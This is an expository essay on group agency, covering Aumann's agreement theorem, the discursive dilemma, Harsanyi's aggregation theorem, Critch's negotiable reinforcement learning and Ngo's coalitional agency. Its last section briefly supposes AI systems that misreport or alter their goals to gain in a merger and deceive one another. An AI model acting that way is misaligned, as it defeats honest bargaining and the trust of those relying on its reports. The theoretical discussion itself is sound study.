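A small card game shows why the step from "everyone knows" to common knowledge matters. A dealer lays one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, face down. She tells Ann whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and she tells Bob only whether it is the 4. Both players know these rules and initially think the four cards equally likely. Each player estimates the chance that the card is the 1 or the 4. The card is the 1. Ann has heard "low", so she says ½. Bob has heard "not the 4", which leaves three cards, so he says ⅓.

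Suppose they keep these figures to themselves. Each can still work out the other's. Ann knows that the card isn't the 4, so she knows what Bob heard. Bob knows that Ann's figure is ½ because it would be ½ whether she heard "low" or "high". They still disagree, which is possible because the figures are not common knowledge. As far as Bob can tell, the card may be the 3. Ann would then have heard "high", and she would have to allow that the card might be the 4, in which case Bob would be certain of an end card. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his figure.

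The disagreement disappears once they start talking. Bob announces ⅓, which rules out the 4 for both of them. Ann announces ½. If the card had been the 3, she would now have said 0, so Bob rules out the 3 as well and moves to ½.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that no disagreement of this kind can survive common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone starts with, and a posterior is the probability she has after learning something. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event $A$ are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. The reason is short. Let $M$ be the set of possibilities that everything they commonly know leaves open. Ann's private information divides $M$ into cases, and her posterior has to be the same number $q_1$ in every one of them, or it would not be common knowledge. Her average over all of $M$ is therefore also $q_1$.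 The same argument gives $q_2$ for Bob, and since they started from one prior $P$,

$$q_1 = P(A \mid M) = q_2$$

The argument fails without the common prior. If Ann thinks this dealer favours the 1 and Bob does not, they can announce every figure and still disagree. The proof also assumes that the prior is common knowledge between them, that both revise their probabilities by the standard rule, that neither has learned anything false, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Few real boards meet all these conditions.

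Even when the conditions hold, people can agree without pooling what they know. Say Ann and Bob each look at a different one of two tossed coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say ½ whatever they see, and this is common knowledge. Together they have enough information to tell whether the coins match, but neither of them knows. The theorem also doesn't cover what people want. Two generals on opposite banks of a river could agree exactly on the chance that the bridge will hold, even if only one of them wants it to.

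### Three judges and a contract

A group usually forms a view by voting, and voting can go wrong in a way that no member's own reasoning does. The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
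|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the majority finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only judge 3 supports both.

The court can avoid contradicting itself in two obvious ways. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant is found not liable. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on the contract and on the breach and derive the verdict from the results, and the defendant is found liable. Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma, because it can face any group that reasons together from common considerations, not just a court.

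One might hope for a cleverer rule than majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a large class of rules fails in the same way. They look for a rule that takes the members' judgments on connected propositions and returns judgments for the group. The group's judgments should be complete (it accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The members' own judgments already meet these standards. The rule has to satisfy three conditions:

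- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of rational members' judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the result for a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

No rule does all this if a group of two or more members has to judge two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

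List and Pettit prove this formally, but the judges' votes are almost enough to show why it holds. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts. "Contract", "breach" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the court to accept "both", which implies "contract", and the court has already rejected "contract". The same thing happens in a larger court with an odd number of judges if we add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept a proposition and half its negation, and a rule that treats the two alike must accept both or neither.

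A group therefore has to give up at least one condition. It can give up universal domain and rely on its members' views being aligned. If the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it, majority voting in an odd-numbered group is consistent, because the result always matches the judgments of the person in the middle. The group can give up anonymity and let one person decide. It can give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. For $k$ propositions, requiring more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes guarantees consistency. With the court's three questions, that means more than two-thirds of the votes, so all three judges would have to agree, and this court would have reached no judgment on any question. Or the group can give up systematicity, as a premise-based group does when it treats some propositions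 as premises and derives the others.

### Beliefs that the members reject

The conclusion-based procedure gives most members the verdict they wanted, so it looks more democratic, but the court can't then explain its verdict by what the majority thinks about the contract and the breach. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose can't keep deciding this way for long, because their earlier decisions become premises for later ones.

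Pettit's example is a political party. In March a majority votes not to raise taxes, and in June a majority votes to spend more on defence. In September the party must decide whether to increase other spending. One member wants no tax rise, more for defence and less for everything else. Another also wants no tax rise, but would cut defence to spend more on everything else. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget adds up, but a third majority vote would commit the party to more spending of both kinds and no new taxes. Pettit expects a party that did this to become a laughing-stock, so it has to let the March and June votes settle the September question. It can sometimes reverse an earlier decision instead, but if it always did so, nobody would take its commitments seriously.

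A group that reasons from premises can believe something that most or even all of its members reject. In the court example, two of the three judges reject the group's verdict. Pettit also describes a case in which every member rejects the group's conclusion. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective, and each of them can bear the loss.

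| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If they vote on the premises, the company concludes that it should make a sacrifice that all three of its owners oppose.

Pettit takes this as a sign of a separate agent. On a widely held view of minds, a system has beliefs and intentions only if it keeps them in rational order. If it believes one thing and learns that a second follows, it has to accept the second or drop the first. Mutual awareness among the members doesn't ensure this, since their votes can still produce contradictory group beliefs. A group that reasons from premises does meet this requirement, and it may hold attitudes that none of its members hold. Pettit grants that such an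 agent is unusual. It perceives and remembers only through its members, it has views on a narrow range of subjects, and its beliefs don't come in degrees of confidence. (Groups that combine probabilities need a pooling rule instead of a vote.) He also denies that he is counting the same people twice, because the group's attitudes are distinct from its members' attitudes even though the group can't exist without them.

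The group's belief still comes from its members' beliefs, but not from their beliefs on that one question. If all three workers had opposed the sacrifice because they thought the danger trivial, the company would have opposed it too, so an outsider who knew only the three votes against it could not tell whether the company supports it. Even if she knew every vote on every question, she would also need to know how the company combines them, because a conclusion-based company with the same three owners keeps the pay rise. List and Pettit also admit that no propositions are naturally the premises, so what a group believes may depend on who drew up the agenda.

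Some critics use that dependence on procedure to argue against irreducible group agents. Flanagan (2017) argues that the case for such agents wrongly assumes that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority. He concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the issue empirically on courts and likewise finds no gap between group attitudes and members' attitudes. On its account, the dilemma shows only that we expect more consistency from a person than from a voting system, which matters for designing institutions but has no bearing on whether groups have minds.

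Members may also vote dishonestly. Suppose worker A thinks the danger is serious but doesn't want to give up his pay rise. If he votes "no" on whether the danger is serious, that premise fails and he keeps the pay rise. The company now officially believes that the danger is not serious, though two of its three owners think it is. A person can deceive herself too, but the company's error comes from competition among its members, and someone who treated the company as one rational agent would not have expected it.

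Pettit's argument fits badly with the idea that shared beliefs create a higher agent, because his evidence for a separate agent appears only when the members disagree. If the three judges had shared all their beliefs, majority voting would have produced those same beliefs on every question, and the court would have held no opinion that its members didn't. His workers do need to share an understanding of how they decide. Pettit suggests that a group gets its common purpose from its conventions and from common knowledge of them. Similarly, a parliament can enact a tax code that no member has read in full, as long as the members know what counts as passing a law.

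### Chess players and ants

Shared beliefs are not enough to make two agents a joint agent. Two chess players both see every piece and know the rules, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They may even agree on who is winning. But an observer who treated the pair as one agent that wants White to win would wrongly expect Black to give away the queen. The players do cooperate by taking turns and keeping to the rules, which may be reason enough for a tournament organiser to treat them as a unit that wants to finish its game. In that case, they are joined by their intention to play a proper game together, not by their shared view of the board.

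Joint action of this kind may not involve a higher agent. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* distinguishes people who do something together, such as two friends cooking dinner, from people who work inside a group agent, such as a university. The friends need attitudes similar enough to unify what they do, but no separate entity cooks the dinner. A university can have attitudes entirely different from those of its staff. The paper's main example, a composite of real cases, is Kira, who helps to run a university's diversity office and believes in its work. After racist graffiti appears on campus and legislators threaten the office's budget, the university issues statements and proposes some actions. Kira helps to carry out a position she doesn't share, because some of these responses seem to her insensitive to her values and aimed instead at balancing student welfare with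 legal and financial stability.

A group can act together without its members sharing beliefs in the ordinary sense. In an ant colony, an ant that meets a scent trail follows it, and we could describe this as a belief that there is food ahead. Ants elsewhere have no such belief, and presumably no ant has a belief about what the colony needs, yet the colony still sends more workers to the food. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the more extreme case of pollinating insects and flowering plants, which may act as a collective without having the same objectives, let alone the same beliefs.

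Some recent models assign the belief to the group directly. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) works out what model of the world a school of fish, taken as a whole, would need for its movements to make sense. This model yields a belief about the direction in which the water gets darker. A fish that senses light only where it is could not tell this direction from a single reading, but the school covers many places at once. The paper hypothesises that the school's movements carry out this inference. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* simulates 100 birds, each of which estimates its own heading from its neighbours' headings and has no notion of "our beliefs" or "our plans". Domenico Maisto and his co-authors call the result a primitive form of joint agency. They stress that it depends heavily on members responding to one another, and cite the proposal that some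 cancers begin when cells stop receiving their neighbours' signals and pursue goals of their own.

*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) adopts the philosopher Seumas Miller's view that shared agency aims at a goal but needs no shared intention, and infers that a group doesn't even have to be collectively aware of its goal. The paper tries to explain what makes agents a group by their "social fabric", the network of ties among them.

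### If goals are beliefs

Active inference offers a way to defend the claim, because it treats an agent's goals as predictions and therefore as beliefs. White predicts that White will win and Black predicts that Black will win, so the chess players don't share all their beliefs. If they did, they would predict the same winner and move their pieces to bring that result about. On this reading, the claim is that parts act as one agent when they share *all* their beliefs, including the ones we normally call goals.

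This version is more likely to be true, but the beliefs must have the same content for both parties. Two players who each think "I will win" have the same thought in one sense, but it sets them against each other. Sharing all beliefs would also help the two agents described earlier, who had identical goals but could still get stuck with the worse of two outcomes. They would at least expect the same choices from each other, though they might both predict the worse outcome and then bring it about.

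On this reading, the claim covers very few groups. Cells, ants and employees specialise, and a firm would not need most of its staff if they all had the same predictions. Even Kulveit, who is drawn to active inference, wants a formalism that allows different beliefs at different levels. The reading also relies mostly on the part of belief that we normally call wanting, which implies that ordinary shared beliefs were never enough. Even active inference modellers find it useful to separate belief from wanting. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, for example, starts with simple agents and then adds the ability to model other minds, the alignment of goals, or both.

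A group of active inference agents is not necessarily an active inference agent itself. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) studies a network of units that each take one of two states and influence one another, as magnetic atoms do. When each unit is a particular kind of active inference agent, the whole network behaves as if it were sampling from a single probability model, so we can describe it as making inferences and holding beliefs of its own. This match is exact but, in the paper's words, "very fragile". It breaks after simple changes to what the individual agents assume or how they interact.

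### What a large group can agree on

If common knowledge of goals does help to bind people together, a group's size may limit which goals it can have. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, an informal set of working notes, conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to establish complicated values as common knowledge. Their members would instead settle on an aim that each can expect the others to choose without discussion, and the safest choice is to keep the group going in roughly its present form. So a large group, if it acts as an agent at all, would mainly want to survive, and perhaps to gain power where that helps. Small groups could keep richer aims. One example in the notes is Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm that was a fairly small family business for most of its almost 1,500 years.

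The notes cite as evidence communist states that turned to nationalism once they needed a strong state. A few chosen examples are weak evidence, and selection could produce the same pattern without any common knowledge. Large groups that neglect their own survival tend to disappear, so most of those we can observe will seem to care about it.

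## Combining the members' goals into one goal

Survival may be the natural aim of a very large group, but smaller groups can take their aims from what their members want, most simply by adding up the members' goals. Softmax denies that an organism's goals are a simple sum of its cells' goals. In 1955, however, the economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions a group's goals must be such a sum of its members' goals. Anyone who agrees with Softmax therefore has to reject at least one of Harsanyi's conditions.

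### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that:

- each member $i$ is an expected utility maximiser with a utility function $u_i$;
- the whole is an expected utility maximiser too, with a utility function $U$;
- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole.

It follows that for every outcome $o$

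$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)+c$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed weight for member $i$ and $c$ is a constant. If the whole also prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, none of the weights has to be negative.

The proof represents each lottery by a list of the members' expected utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the whole is too. The whole's expected utility therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, the expected utility of the toss is the average of theirs, both for each member and for the whole. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average. The only functions of the list with this property are weighted sums plus a constant, so the whole's expected utility must have that form.

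The result excludes some goals that look attractive. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. They might want the whole to value fairness, for instance by maximizing the product of their shares. It would then prefer giving each of them four cakes and throwing two away (4 × 4 = 16) to tossing a coin for all ten, because the product is 0 however the coin lands. But Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them five cakes on average. A whole that added their utilities would also prefer the toss, because the total would be 10 instead of 8.

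Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we count Alice's cakes in halves, her utilities double, so her weight must halve to keep the whole's choices the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. Once the weights are fixed, the members' goals completely determine the whole's goal. That goal is the whole's own only in the weaker sense that it can differ from each member's.

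### A bet on rain

In Harsanyi's setting everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose instead that Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Talking may not bring them to agree, since Aumann's theorem only covers people who start from the same prior. They consider a bet in which Bob pays Alice 10 if it rains and she pays him 10 if it stays dry. If their utilities are linear in money, Alice expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Bob also expects to gain 6, because he thinks there is an 80% chance it will stay dry.

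A whole that gives Alice and Bob equal weight is indifferent to this bet, even though both of them want it. Whether or not it rains, one member's gain cancels the other's loss, so the whole values the bet at zero whatever probability it gives to rain.

Unequal weights only help if they are extreme. If the whole gives Alice more weight, it approves of the bet only if it expects her to gain on average. She would risk almost 40 to win 10, and Bob would take the other side, so to approve of every such bet the whole must put the chance of rain at 80% or more. But if it put the chance above 80%, it would approve of some gambles that Alice and Bob would both refuse, in which both win money from an outsider if it rains and lose money if it doesn't. The whole must therefore put the chance at exactly 80%, as Alice does.

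Now suppose the outsider offers Bob an even bet of 10 on a dry day, and offers Alice a small gift if the whole allows the bet. Both want to accept. The whole, which shares Alice's belief, expects Bob to lose 6. If it gives Bob's goals any weight, it will refuse when the gift is small enough. So a whole that favours Alice can avoid overruling the two when they agree only if it has the same beliefs and goals as Alice. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

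Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. They considered procedures that form a group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from the members' values, keep any probability that all the members share, and never pick an option when all the members prefer another. Every such procedure takes the group's beliefs from a single member. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences has to copy one member entirely. If the group must also prefer an option that one member likes better and nobody likes less, even copying fails, because the copied member may be indifferent between two options when another member prefers one of them.

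One could reply that the group should overrule Alice and Bob. They agree about the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one of them has badly misjudged it. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made this point in 2004 with the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. They required the group to respect unanimity only when members agree on the probabilities of the relevant events. Under this weaker requirement, the group's utility is again a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

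These results are the best support so far for the claim about shared beliefs. Members who agree on probabilities can have very different goals and still form a whole with one fixed goal that never conflicts with their unanimous preferences. If they disagree on probabilities, such a whole generally has to copy one of them. The chess players show that shared beliefs are still not enough to make a group an agent, since we can add up White's and Black's utilities but neither player chooses moves based on the total.

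### Weights that follow the evidence

The AI researcher Andrew Critch found a way to serve people with different beliefs without overruling them, by letting the weights on their goals change. In his work on negotiable reinforcement learning, two parties build one machine to act for both of them over time. The machine's policy should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs.

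Suppose Alice and Bob's machine has to allocate ten cakes tomorrow. If it splits them equally, each gets five. If it gives all ten to Alice when it rains and all ten to Bob when it doesn't, each expects eight. Both would choose the second policy, so a machine that ignored the weather would miss an improvement they both want.

Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy always has this character. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the machine acts to maximise

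$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(h)\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i \mid h\big]$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that party $i$ negotiated at the start, $P_i(h)$ is the probability that party $i$'s beliefs gave to those observations, and the last factor is the utility that party $i$ now expects. A party's influence grows when it predicts events well and shrinks when it predicts them badly.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and keep their forecasts of an 80% and a 20% chance of rain every day, one rainy day shifts the ratio of their weights to 4 to 1, and a second shifts it to 16 to 1. If the second day is dry instead, their weights become equal again. Both accept these shifts in advance because each expects the other to lose influence.

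An outsider could still describe the machine as a single, odd expected utility maximiser. It would start by giving equal probability to worlds where Alice is right about the weather and only her goals matter, and worlds where Bob is right and only his goals matter. As the rain continues, the machine becomes more confident that it is in one of Alice's worlds. Its beliefs can't be separated from its goals, so it doesn't contradict Hylland and Zeckhauser, who required a group to form the two separately.

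The arrangement is good for everyone only at the time they sign it. After two rainy days, Bob has about 6% of the total weight. He has lost influence over every decision, including those unrelated to rain, so he would now prefer to leave.

### Members with vetoes

Members may also refuse to hand over their power to decide. In *Why Subagents?*, which described the pizza lover who never trades, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that committees with vetoes are common. A committee that accepts a change only if no member objects can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences don't go round in a circle. Such preferences may be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the system would keep whichever one it already has.

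Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Suppose someone offers traders $5,000 for five shares. Any combination of shareholders could supply the shares, and each combination would leave the money in different hands. The market may then respond differently to the next offer, although it has made the same sale. No trader will give money away just to change the distribution of wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between the possible distributions. When a reader objected that the unanimity rule explained all of this behavior and the subagents none of it, Wentworth agreed that most of the explanation lay in how the subagents interact.

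Wentworth later changed his mind about whether a committee lasts when its members have vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members will tend to make contracts that turn them into a single utility maximiser. Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
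| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone sometimes offers to replace John and David's pizza with a different one, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. We can't treat these vetoes as indifference on the pair's part. If mushroom were as good as anchovy to the pair, and anchovy as good as pepperoni, then mushroom would be as good as pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

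Because of that shared preference, they could both gain from a deal in which John promises not to veto the change from mushroom to anchovy if David promises not to veto the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether David should agree depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they expect 20 evenings when they have mushroom and can get anchovy, and 60 when they have anchovy and can get pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 60 × 2 − 20 × 1 = 100, but David gains 20 × 2 and loses 60 × 1, which leaves him 20 worse off.

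John and David can fix this with a lottery when they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability ⅓. On average, 20 evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, for a net change of 20 fewer mushroom evenings and 20 more pepperoni evenings. Each of them expects to gain 20.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar lottery is available whenever two options have a clear order and the system can't compare either with a third. If nothing prevents the members from striking such bargains, they will keep doing so until no such set of three options remains, and the system's preferences will then fit a utility function. Economists usually deny that real markets behave like one agent. If they are right, this argument implies that someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

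The argument is presented as a sketch and assumes that David and John expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, although bets or insurance might fix this. It also assumes that contracts are cheap and that the parties know enough about each other. One commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation can't always be brought to make every trade that would benefit both. If only David knows how much he likes anchovy, he may hold out for better terms and end up with no contract.

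In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, a veto by members who look no further than the next trade. If an agent with mushroom instead looked ahead and knew that accepting anchovy tonight would bring an offer of pepperoni tomorrow, it could accept both trades without first completing its preferences. A later proof shows that, however large the decision tree, an agent with incomplete preferences can choose so that no other course of action would predictably leave it better off by its own standards.

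Thornley's objection is strongest for a single mind. The contract makes David and John better off, but a person with incomplete preferences may have no inner David and John to sign it, since incomplete preferences can also come from a lack of information or time to think. People can sign contracts and benefit from them, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies more directly to firms and markets, whose members are people, than to minds.

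### Ngo's case against the weighted sum

Richard Ngo thinks a weighted sum is a poor goal for a coalition, even when its members could agree on one. His example is Alice and Bob, whose utilities rise in proportion to the number of cakes they get. If the whole gives Alice more weight, she gets all the cakes, and if it gives Bob more weight, he does. With equal weights, the whole doesn't care who gets them, so the smallest bribe would persuade it to take every cake from one and give it to the other. None of these weightings ensures that the whole continues to respect the interests of both.

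A commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken Alice's utility function seriously. If she values the tenth cake as much as the first, she should accept getting slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none the other half. A combined agent that weights Alice and Bob equally could therefore give each cake to whoever is easier to supply, and both would expect to gain. If Alice and Bob each valued every additional cake less than the last, maximizing the sum of their utilities would produce a sensible split. For example, if each one's utility is the square root of their share, five cakes each gives a total of 4.47, while ten cakes for one of them gives 3.16.

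Ngo conceded these points but said the deal breaks down in less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would have a reason to misreport how costly they are to supply. Whoever realised that no more cakes were coming would have a reason to leave. And an ally of Alice could offer the coalition cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but a whole that preferred the toss to both of its possible results would violate the independence axiom, so it would not be an expected utility maximiser. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ also prefers a gamble between $A$ and $C$ to the same gamble with $B$ in place of $A$. An agent that satisfies the axiom never strictly prefers a gamble between two options to both of them.

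Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. His work on what he calls geometric rationality uses Nash bargaining, in which a group chooses the option with the highest product of its members' expected utilities. The coin toss gives Alice and Bob five expected cakes each, so its product is 25. Giving Alice all the cakes has a product of 0, and giving each of them four has a product of 16, so the whole prefers the toss. It doesn't overrule its members as the earlier fair-minded whole did, because it multiplies the shares they expect rather than the shares they end up with. Harsanyi's proof doesn't apply here, because it requires the whole to value a toss halfway between its two results.

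The usual objection is that a whole like this can't stop tossing the coin. When the coin lands in Alice's favour, the whole again prefers another toss to giving her everything. According to Ngo, Garrabrant answers that a rational agent should be able to commit itself to a value such as fairness through an earlier agreement. The toss was fair, so the whole gives Alice the cakes. Bob still has a strong reason to break the agreement, because he now gets nothing from keeping it.

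The weighted sum also has a problem with lying, because it usually relies on members to report how much they value something, and they can exaggerate. Suppose a whole gives a single cake to whoever reports the higher value. Alice values it at 6 and Bob at 8, but Alice can get it by reporting 100. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from the pollution study solves this with payments. If Alice exaggerated to win, she would have to pay Bob's reported value of 8 for something worth 6 to her, so she would do better to tell the truth. The weighted sum can therefore still work when members can lie, but it needs a currency and someone to collect the payments.

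Ngo concludes that agents who can't guarantee one another's honesty should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each member does best by following. His main example is "I cut, you choose", in which Alice divides a cake into two pieces she values equally and Bob takes the one he prefers. Neither has to tell the other anything, and each can be sure of getting at least half the cake's value by their own estimate.

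The example doesn't quite meet Ngo's standard. If a cake is half chocolate and half lemon, and Alice likes both flavours equally but knows that Bob wants only chocolate, she can cut off a piece with slightly more than half of the chocolate and no lemon. Bob takes it, and Alice keeps almost three-quarters of the cake. By exploiting what she knows, she gets more than she would by cutting the cake in half, although Bob still gets his guaranteed share.

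Ngo also lists more general procedures. Each member could control one type of decision, or the group could pick a member at random to make each decision. The members could vote, or one of them could choose who decides. They could also use different procedures for different types of decision. All of these give members a kind of control even in situations nobody foresaw. A detailed plan for every situation would be efficient in theory, but no real group could write one, so Ngo expects members to bargain over procedures rather than outcomes. He admits that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design and that there is little work on how to bargain over them.

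### Markets, auctions and votes

A procedure like "I cut, you choose" can divide a cake, but it doesn't obviously have beliefs or goals. Ngo tries to recover beliefs and goals by starting with an active inference agent instead of a procedure. Inside such an agent, higher layers predict what lower layers will do, and lower layers send back the errors in those predictions. Ngo counts any roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals as a subagent. Under a strict standard of consistency, a subagent may be only a few beliefs and desires about one object, while a looser standard may allow a whole ideology to count as one.

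These subagents will often make conflicting predictions. Normally the agent would average them and give more weight to the confident ones, but this rewards exaggeration. If Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80%, Bob reports 20%, and the agent takes a simple average, Alice can raise the result from 50% to 60% by claiming to be certain of rain. Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market. Subagents would trade shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the agent would use the price as its estimate of the event's probability.

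Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal amounts of money, and each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard rule for cautious gamblers. The price of a share in rain settles at 0.5. If it rains, Alice ends up with 80% of the money and Bob with 20%, the same 4 : 1 ratio as their weights in Critch's machine after one rainy day. If their forecasts stay the same, the next day's price is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Ngo takes Critch's result as evidence that subagents who bargain over procedures would end up with something like a prediction market. The subagents also have an incentive to remove contradictions from the market's prices. If shares in "rain" and "no rain" both cost 0.6, a subagent can sell one of each for 1.2 and pay out only 1.

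Plans need a different mechanism because carrying out a complicated plan requires coordinating every part of it, whereas someone who only expects it to happen can profit by predicting any part. One subagent therefore needs temporary control over many actions at once. If the group gave control to whichever subagent promised the most, each subagent would have a reason to overstate the value of its plan.

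Ngo's solution is an auction, based on work by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the plan earns. A subagent that expects a reward of 6 but bids 10 expects to lose 4 if it wins. Ngo says that rational subagents will therefore never bid more than they expect to receive. One commenter objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals and recover the loss later.

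In the auction, someone must decide how much reward a plan has earned, and the subagents may want different things. A prediction market can't settle whether honesty matters more than kindness, because no later event will reveal the answer in the way that tomorrow's weather will reveal whether Alice or Bob was right about rain. Ngo therefore proposes that subagents vote on values. He follows Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model a person's moral uncertainty as a parliament in which different moral views have seats. Their parliament uses a random ballot, so an option that receives 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

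This rule encourages compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob each have half the votes, and each values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third option at 0.8. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, so both gain by agreeing to vote for the third option. Pairs that have reached a compromise can then bargain with other pairs, forming coalitions in layers. But the rule also rewards threats, because a subagent that starts from an extreme position can demand more for giving it up.

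A random ballot is the same as the pollution study's "random dictator" rule, under which the countries looked least like single agents. But in Ngo's version, the whole can treat the vote shares as a target instead of drawing a winner, and judge each plan by how far its expected results are from that target. The target is a probability distribution over outcomes, which is how active inference represents goals.

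Ngo's central conjecture, the coalitional agency hypothesis, is that ideal expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would in many cases arrive at something like these markets, auctions and votes. We could then infer the coalition's beliefs from its market prices and its goals from its votes. Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative. He has not proved the conjecture, and the theorems he has since published with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor concern a simpler question about agents that consist of probability distributions.

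### Would a coalition stay a coalition?

Several readers thought Ngo's coalition would turn into an ordinary utility maximiser. One argued that two merging AI systems should want a result on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. If a merger is not on the frontier, some other merger would be better for both.

Every point on the frontier maximises a weighted sum for a geometric reason, as in Kosoy's test. Each thing Alice and Bob could do together is a point on a graph of her expected utility against his. Since they can toss coins between options, the set of these points has no dents, so every point on its outer edge lies farthest out in some direction. That direction corresponds to a pair of weights. If the edge is curved, only one point maximises the sum for those weights. If it is flat, as with the cakes, the two toss a coin to decide which utility maximiser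 to become. The commenter expected realistic agents to have complicated preferences and therefore a curved edge.

The argument is correct for members who have the same beliefs, but it doesn't show that they can reach the frontier. In reply, Ngo gave the example of a married couple in which each spouse is responsible for some of the decisions. If they haven't had time to talk, their choices may clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but the other would refuse because the dictator would have no reason to keep doing so. Ngo thinks democratic countries accept the inefficiency of political competition for the same reason. His theory covers only mergers that the members can build from themselves as they are, and this limit may prevent them from reaching the frontier.

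Another commenter suggested a way around the problem of trust, based on an earlier proposal by Tim Freeman. Two AI systems could build a successor under joint supervision, check that it runs the code they agreed on, hand over their resources to it and shut down. Neither would then need to trust the other's promises.

Ngo answered that this works only if each system's code contains an explicit utility function to merge. Nobody could combine two neural networks this way if their goals were hidden in millions of uninterpretable numbers. Even with explicit goals, a system could gain from changing itself before the merger. For example, a system that has claimed to get very angry without cake might change itself so that it really does, and so get more cake. The commenter thought that a superintelligent system could estimate the other's original goals from its history. Ngo doubted this, because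 equally intelligent systems would put as much effort into deceiving each other as into detecting deception.

In the same exchange, Ngo came to think that how easily groups can merge depends mostly on whether their goals are simple enough for others to understand. Companies can merge partly because "maximise shareholder value" is close to an explicit goal. Spain could unite through a royal marriage because the interests of two rulers stood in for the confused interests of two countries. These examples suggest that a group that wants to merge may first have to simplify its goals, which would leave out much of what its members care about.

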